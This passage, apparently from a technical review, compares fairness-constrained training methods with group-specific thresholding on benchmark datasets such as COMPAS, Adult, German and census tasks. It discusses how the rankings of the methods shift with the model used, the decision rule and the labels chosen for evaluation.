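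| COMPAS | 0.67 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.06 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.76 / 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.81 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.03 |
| German | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.02 |
| Drug | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.77 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.04 |

Among the linear models, FERM and the new thresholds performed about equally well. FERM was two to four points more accurate on four datasets, but these differences are within the spread between repetitions. On Adult, the thresholds were three points more accurate, which is too large a difference to be chance. In the first column, another way of setting thresholds left far smaller gaps on the same data, which makes it more likely that the post-processing baseline in the FERM experiments was weak.

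Changing the model made a bigger difference. The random forest with thresholds was at least as accurate as every linear method on all five datasets, and its DEO never exceeded 0.04. This agrees with Cruz and Hardt's advice to start from the most accurate model available.

When no method could use the group at decision time, the logistic regression of Chzhen and colleagues and FERM differed by at most 0.01 in DEO and 0.04 in accuracy on every dataset. On Adult, both were hardly better than a constant classifier. These results do not show that post-processing makes fair training unnecessary for linear models.

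### The covariance constraint against the reduction

Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, ran logistic regression with the covariance constraint and with the reduction on the same data, alongside about 25 other combinations of models and methods. They tested both of Zafar and colleagues' versions of the constraint, but left out post-processing.

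Jones and colleagues compared models on eight tasks: Titanic survival, German, Adult with groups by gender and by race, and four synthetic datasets. They turned scores into decisions in two ways, by approving everyone with a score above 0.5 or by setting the threshold so that about 20% of people were approved. In each of the 16 cases, they looked for the most accurate model whose ratio of positive rates was above 0.8 on both training and test data. The covariance constraint produced that model in nine cases and the reduction in one.

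This is the most direct evidence in favour of constrained ERM for logistic regression, but the test disadvantaged the reduction for reasons that have little to do with fairness. The reduction's randomised classifier gives only coarse scores, and it could reach the 20% approval rate only on the Titanic data. Thresholding at 0.5 probably also turned the mixture into a weighted vote, which loses the fairness guarantee.

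Jones and colleagues also scored each method by its average performance over all thresholds and all settings of its fairness parameter. For the reduction, they varied the tolerance from 0 to 1. Most of that range is above the ordinary classifier's violation and so has no effect. On Adult, for example, the gap between men and women in the labels themselves is only 0.19. They found that the reduction's fairness improved only over a small part of the range, so it scored poorly. A user who chose a sensible tolerance would avoid this problem.

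The best method also depended on which of the two rules was used to turn scores into decisions. The same method won under both rules only on Adult with groups defined by race. The reported figures come from the most accurate of three to five repetitions on test data, so they are somewhat optimistic, and small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

### How rankings change

Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on neural networks, including exponentiated gradient and the group thresholds of Cruz and Hardt. One task was to predict who has public health insurance. They measured unfairness as the largest relative difference between a group's positive rate and the overall rate, here checking each protected attribute separately. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 78.8%. These are the best accuracies within each limit:

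| Largest permitted relative difference | Exponentiated gradient | Group thresholds | Other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49.6% | 77.5% | none met the limit |
| 0.30 | 72.3% | 78.3% | none met the limit |
| 0.50 | 72.3% | 78.9% | up to 78.9% |

The thresholds met the strictest limit and lost little more than one point of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient also met it, but was no more accurate than a coin toss. Even at the loosest limit, where most other methods matched the ordinary network, it was more than six points behind. The fairness limit cannot explain most of that loss, which may have come from combining the algorithm with a neural network. On the same family of census tasks, Cruz and Hardt had found exponentiated gradient with boosted trees to be one of the best training methods.

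The ranking reversed when Defrance and colleagues evaluated scores instead of decisions, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Exponentiated gradient and group thresholds then ranked near the bottom, with AUCs of at most about 71%, while a method that penalises unfair scores matched the ordinary network's 81.2%. A lender whose staff use a score to help make the final decision may therefore need a different method from a lender that automates the decision.

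Rankings can also depend on which labels are used to measure accuracy. Defrance and colleagues trained models on people's biased predictions of 856 students' results, in a dataset that also recorded the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions, as usual, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best conventional trade-off did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, but it shows a limit of Cruz and Hardt's finding, because thresholds that are optimal for a set of labels may not be optimal for the outcome that the labels are meant to record.

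*FFB* covered 45,079 training runs of methods that act during training, but did not include FERM or the reductions. The best method overall was HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between predictions and group, though it did less well on images. The benchmark's findings about the data are more relevant to linear models. Over ten random splits and seeds, an ordinary network on German had an accuracy of 75% (standard deviation 2 points) and violated equalised odds between men and women by 14 points (standard deviation 12), so a single split of German can make almost any method look fair or unfair.

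The benchmark advises against using German for this reason, and against several other datasets because ordinary models are already nearly fair on them. When there are only two groups, the latter include three of the five census tasks that Cruz and Hardt used. This problem comes from the data, so it affects comparisons of linear models too.

### Neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved to neural networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* compared four algorithms on census income data from Oklahoma, with a constraint on the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. An algorithm based on the augmented Lagrangian gave one of the best compromises between fairness and accuracy. On test data, it lowered the gap in positive rates from about 0.20 to 0.17 and raised the error from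 20.9% to 22.3%.

The ranking of these algorithms matters little for linear models with a convex constraint, because any good solver can train them. It is more relevant that most of the gap in decisions remained, as it did with FERM on CelebA, even though the algorithm had met its constraint on the training data.

In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) give a network a final layer that replaces each batch of scores with the nearest scores that satisfy a fairness constraint. Because the layer is present during training, the rest of the network can adapt to it. They report better results than with Lagrangian penalties or with the same correction applied only after training. For small batches, they use a running penalty that lets a single batch violate the constraint but keeps the long-run average within it.

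As in FERM, the guarantee applies to average scores, not approval rates. If the constraint is equal mean scores and "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the layer shifts each group's scores by a constant. For a batch with the lender's mix of applicants and a gap of 0.5 in mean scores, it would lower every score in group a by 0.15 and raise every score in group b by 0.35. On a linear model, this has the same effect as a separate threshold for each group, so the lender would again need to know every applicant's group.
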